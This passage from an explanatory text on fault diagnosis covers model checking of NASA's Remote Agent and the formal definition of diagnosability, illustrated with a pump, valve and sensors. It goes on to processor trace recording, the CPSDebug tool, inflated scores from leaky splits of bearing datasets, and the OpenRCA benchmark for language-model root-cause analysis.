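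A replica can also differ from the spacecraft in its data. At the start of the flight test, the planner searched much longer for a schedule than it had on the ground the day before. The engineers later found that the spacecraft and the replica held different lists of target asteroids.

### The same mistake two years earlier

A group at NASA's Ames Research Center had already found the same kind of mistake in Remote Agent. In 1997 it checked part of the executive with Spin, the model checker that NASA later used on Toyota's software. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the group found five errors. In one, a monitoring task could check for new events, find none, and miss an event that arrived just before the task went to sleep.

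The search took at most 20 seconds, but preparing for it took about 12 person-weeks because the researchers had to reduce roughly 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model by hand. They set out to evaluate the method, not to approve Remote Agent for flight, and did not have the resources to check everything. After the 1997 study ended, the programmers wrote the code that later failed.

When the deadlock occurred, the group tried to find the cause in a weekend without help from the Remote Agent team. One subgroup read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The other built a small model from those lines, and the model checker found the deadlock.

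The test was not fully blind, because the researchers knew that the failure involved communication between two processes, and members of both subgroups recognised the pattern from 1997. Their experience narrowed the search, and the model checker then proved that the suspected sequence could occur. The case is still strong evidence for model checking, since the method had found in advance the kind of error that thousands of test runs missed. Programmers could also have taken a simpler precaution after the 1997 finding by searching all new code for a check followed by an unprotected sleep.

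Livingstone could not have diagnosed the deadlock. Its model covered hardware such as switches and thrusters, and the fault was in the software that sent them commands.

### When readings can identify a fault

Livingstone looked for the best explanation of the readings it had. Before building a machine, a designer can ask the more basic question of whether its readings will ever be enough to diagnose a fault. Meera Sampath and four colleagues stated this question precisely in their 1995 paper *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems*.

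They describe a system as a set of possible sequences of events. An observer can see some events, such as commands and sensor readings, but can't see others, including the faults. Let *s* be any sequence that ends with fault *f*, and let *t* be any continuation of it. Let *P* be the operation that deletes every event the observer can't see. The fault is diagnosable if there is a number *n* such that, for every *s* and *t*:

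if *t* contains at least *n* events, then every possible sequence *w* with *P*(*w*) = *P*(*st*) contains *f*

Within a fixed number of steps after the fault, the observer must be able to establish that it has happened, because no fault-free sequence could have produced the same observations. The definition assumes that the system never stops and never runs forever without an observable event.

A pump pushes water through a valve, with a flow sensor after the valve. The controller turns on the pump, opens the valve and takes a reading every second. We assume for now that the sensor works and that at most one part fails. If either the pump fails or the valve sticks closed, every later reading is "no flow". The observer can't distinguish the two faults however long it waits, so no value of *n* is large enough and neither fault is diagnosable.

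A pressure sensor between the pump and the valve solves the problem.

| Condition | Flow after the valve | Pressure between pump and valve |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts work | Yes | Normal |
| Pump dead | No | Low |
| Valve stuck closed | No | High |

The first reading after either fault now identifies it, so *n* is 1. Without the extra sensor, a mechanic would have to guess which part to replace, or remove both and test them.

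The sensor may be unnecessary if both faults call for the same response. Sampath and colleagues let the designer put several faults into one group and ask only whether the observer can identify the group. If the pump and valve come as a single replaceable unit, "no flow" is enough to show what to replace. Livingstone's pair of thruster valves is a similar case.

The result also depends on the assumption that only one part fails. If the pump dies and the valve then sticks, the readings are "no flow" and "low pressure", as they are for a dead pump alone. The mechanic would discover the stuck valve only after replacing the pump.

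### The cost of checking, and faults missing from the model

Sampath and colleagues test for diagnosability by building a second state machine, the diagnoser, which tracks every condition the system could be in given the observations so far. Each diagnoser state is a set of these possible conditions, so the diagnoser can be exponentially larger than the original model. For example, a model with 20 states could require a diagnoser with more than a million states.

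In 2001 Shengbing Jiang and colleagues published a test that needs much less computation. It searches for two sequences that look the same to the observer and can continue forever, one with the fault and one without. The work grows with the fourth power of the number of states, which is 160,000 for 20 states. The size of the model is still the limit, as it was for Rushby's autopilot, and Deep Space 1's 12 switches would already have been too many for a direct check.

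A fault missing from the model is harder to diagnose. Suppose the pipe bursts between the pump and the pressure sensor. The flow stops and the pressure falls, and the table lists those symptoms under a dead pump. The diagnosis is wrong, and the mathematical test does not detect the error because it covers only the faults the designer listed.

Livingstone's designers partly allowed for this by giving most parts an "unknown" failure mode that fits any behaviour. If the flow continued while the pressure sensor read zero, Livingstone could detect a failure even if no listed one fitted. But the burst pipe's symptoms exactly match a listed pump failure, so Livingstone would still diagnose that instead.

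Some faults arise from how parts combine. *Cyber-Physical Specification Mismatches* (Nguyen, Hoque et al., 2018) cites a recall of 1.5 million Hondas. The company had improved a transmission bearing between model years without updating the transmission's control software, and the combination could damage the transmission and stall the car. The paper presents a program that runs a model of a system, infers rules that its signals appear to obey, and looks for conflicts with assumptions built into the software. Engineers could repeat this after each hardware change.

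### Recording what the processor did

Pathfinder's software recorded its own events, which used some of the processor's time. Many modern processors have separate circuits that record which instructions run. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (Weiss, Gautham and colleagues, 2021) explains that the main difficulty is the amount of data. Recording the address of every instruction on a processor that runs a billion a second would produce 32 gigabits a second. The circuits reduce this to one gigabit a second or less by recording only the points where the program departs from its normal order, since an engineer with a copy of the program can work out the rest.

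Even at one gigabit a second, a minute of recording fills 7.5 gigabytes. In practice, recordings last a few seconds at most, so the fault has to lead to a visible failure within that time. Weiss and colleagues describe equipment that checks the processor's activity against a set of rules as it runs. When the processor breaks a rule, the equipment stops recording and keeps the events that came before. Pathfinder's scheduling task did much the same when it found a missed deadline. In a car, a rule might require the task that reads the accelerator pedal to run every few milliseconds, which would catch the "task death" that Barr described in the Camry.

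Such recordings are most useful for faults that are hard to reproduce. Weiss and colleagues cite a study of 520 software faults from 18 space missions, which classified 61.4% as recurring reliably under the same conditions and 36.5% as seeming random because their causes are complex.

### Finding the first abnormal signal

A complete recording can contain hundreds of signals, and engineers still have to find the important ones. In *Automatic Failure Explanation in CPS Models*, Bartocci, Manjunath and colleagues (2019) presented CPSDebug, a program to help engineers find them in computer models of control systems. They demonstrated it on an aircraft elevator model with 361 internal signals.

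The researchers ran 150 tests, one of which failed because two position sensors on the left elevator stopped working, the first at two seconds and the second at four. From the 149 successful tests, the program learned 96 rules that always held for the signals. For example, if two signals had the values 1 and 3, then 2 and 2, then 4 and 0, it might learn that they add up to 4. It then checked which rules the failed test broke and when it first broke each one.

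The failed test broke 17 rules. The signals involved belonged to only five blocks of the model, so an engineer could start with those blocks instead of 361 signals. The violations began at about two and four seconds, when the sensors failed. The order of events was also useful, because the visible failure came only after the second sensor had stopped.

Rules learned in this way describe what happened in the successful tests, which may not be what the design requires. Under one rule, the failure flags for the two left sensors always had the same value. A single sensor failure would break that rule, although the elevator system can tolerate one. A broken rule gives an engineer a good place to start looking, but it doesn't prove there is a fault. The program also needs access to internal signals, which a mechanic with a code reader doesn't have.

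### Diagnosis by machine learning

Building a detailed model takes a lot of work. Dowdeswell and colleagues, who surveyed 127 papers on fault diagnosis, see machine learning as a possible way to avoid this work, because a program can learn the signs of a fault from recorded examples. They also found wide use of hybrids that combine learning with a model.

Many programs that learn to diagnose faults have scored above 99% on a popular dataset from Case Western Reserve University, which contains vibration recordings from healthy bearings and from bearings that researchers damaged deliberately. In 2025 João Paulo Vieira and colleagues showed that common ways of dividing this and similar datasets into training and test data inflate the scores.

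The problem arises when researchers cut each recording into short clips and divide the clips at random between the training and test sets. Suppose there are ten bearings with 100 clips each. Clips from every bearing will probably end up in both sets, so a program can score well by recognising individual bearings. It may then fail on a new bearing, which is the case that matters to a mechanic. Vieira and colleagues recommend keeping all the clips from each bearing in the same set. They also found that the number of different bearings used in training has a large effect on performance.

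Language models can work with a wider range of evidence, including written logs, fault messages and source code. OpenRCA, a test set that Junjielong Xu and colleagues presented in 2025, contains 335 failures from three large business software systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of logs and measurements. For each failure, the model has to identify some combination of when it began, which component caused it and why. Claude 3.5 did best in the original study, solving 11.3% of the cases with a program designed to help it search the data.

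That error rate does not describe current models, which are much better. The test also concerned business software, which usually keeps far more records than a car or a tractor. A better model can search those records more thoroughly, but it can't recover a reading that nobody stored. If the only record were "no flow", neither a model nor a mechanic could tell the dead pump from the stuck valve without another test.
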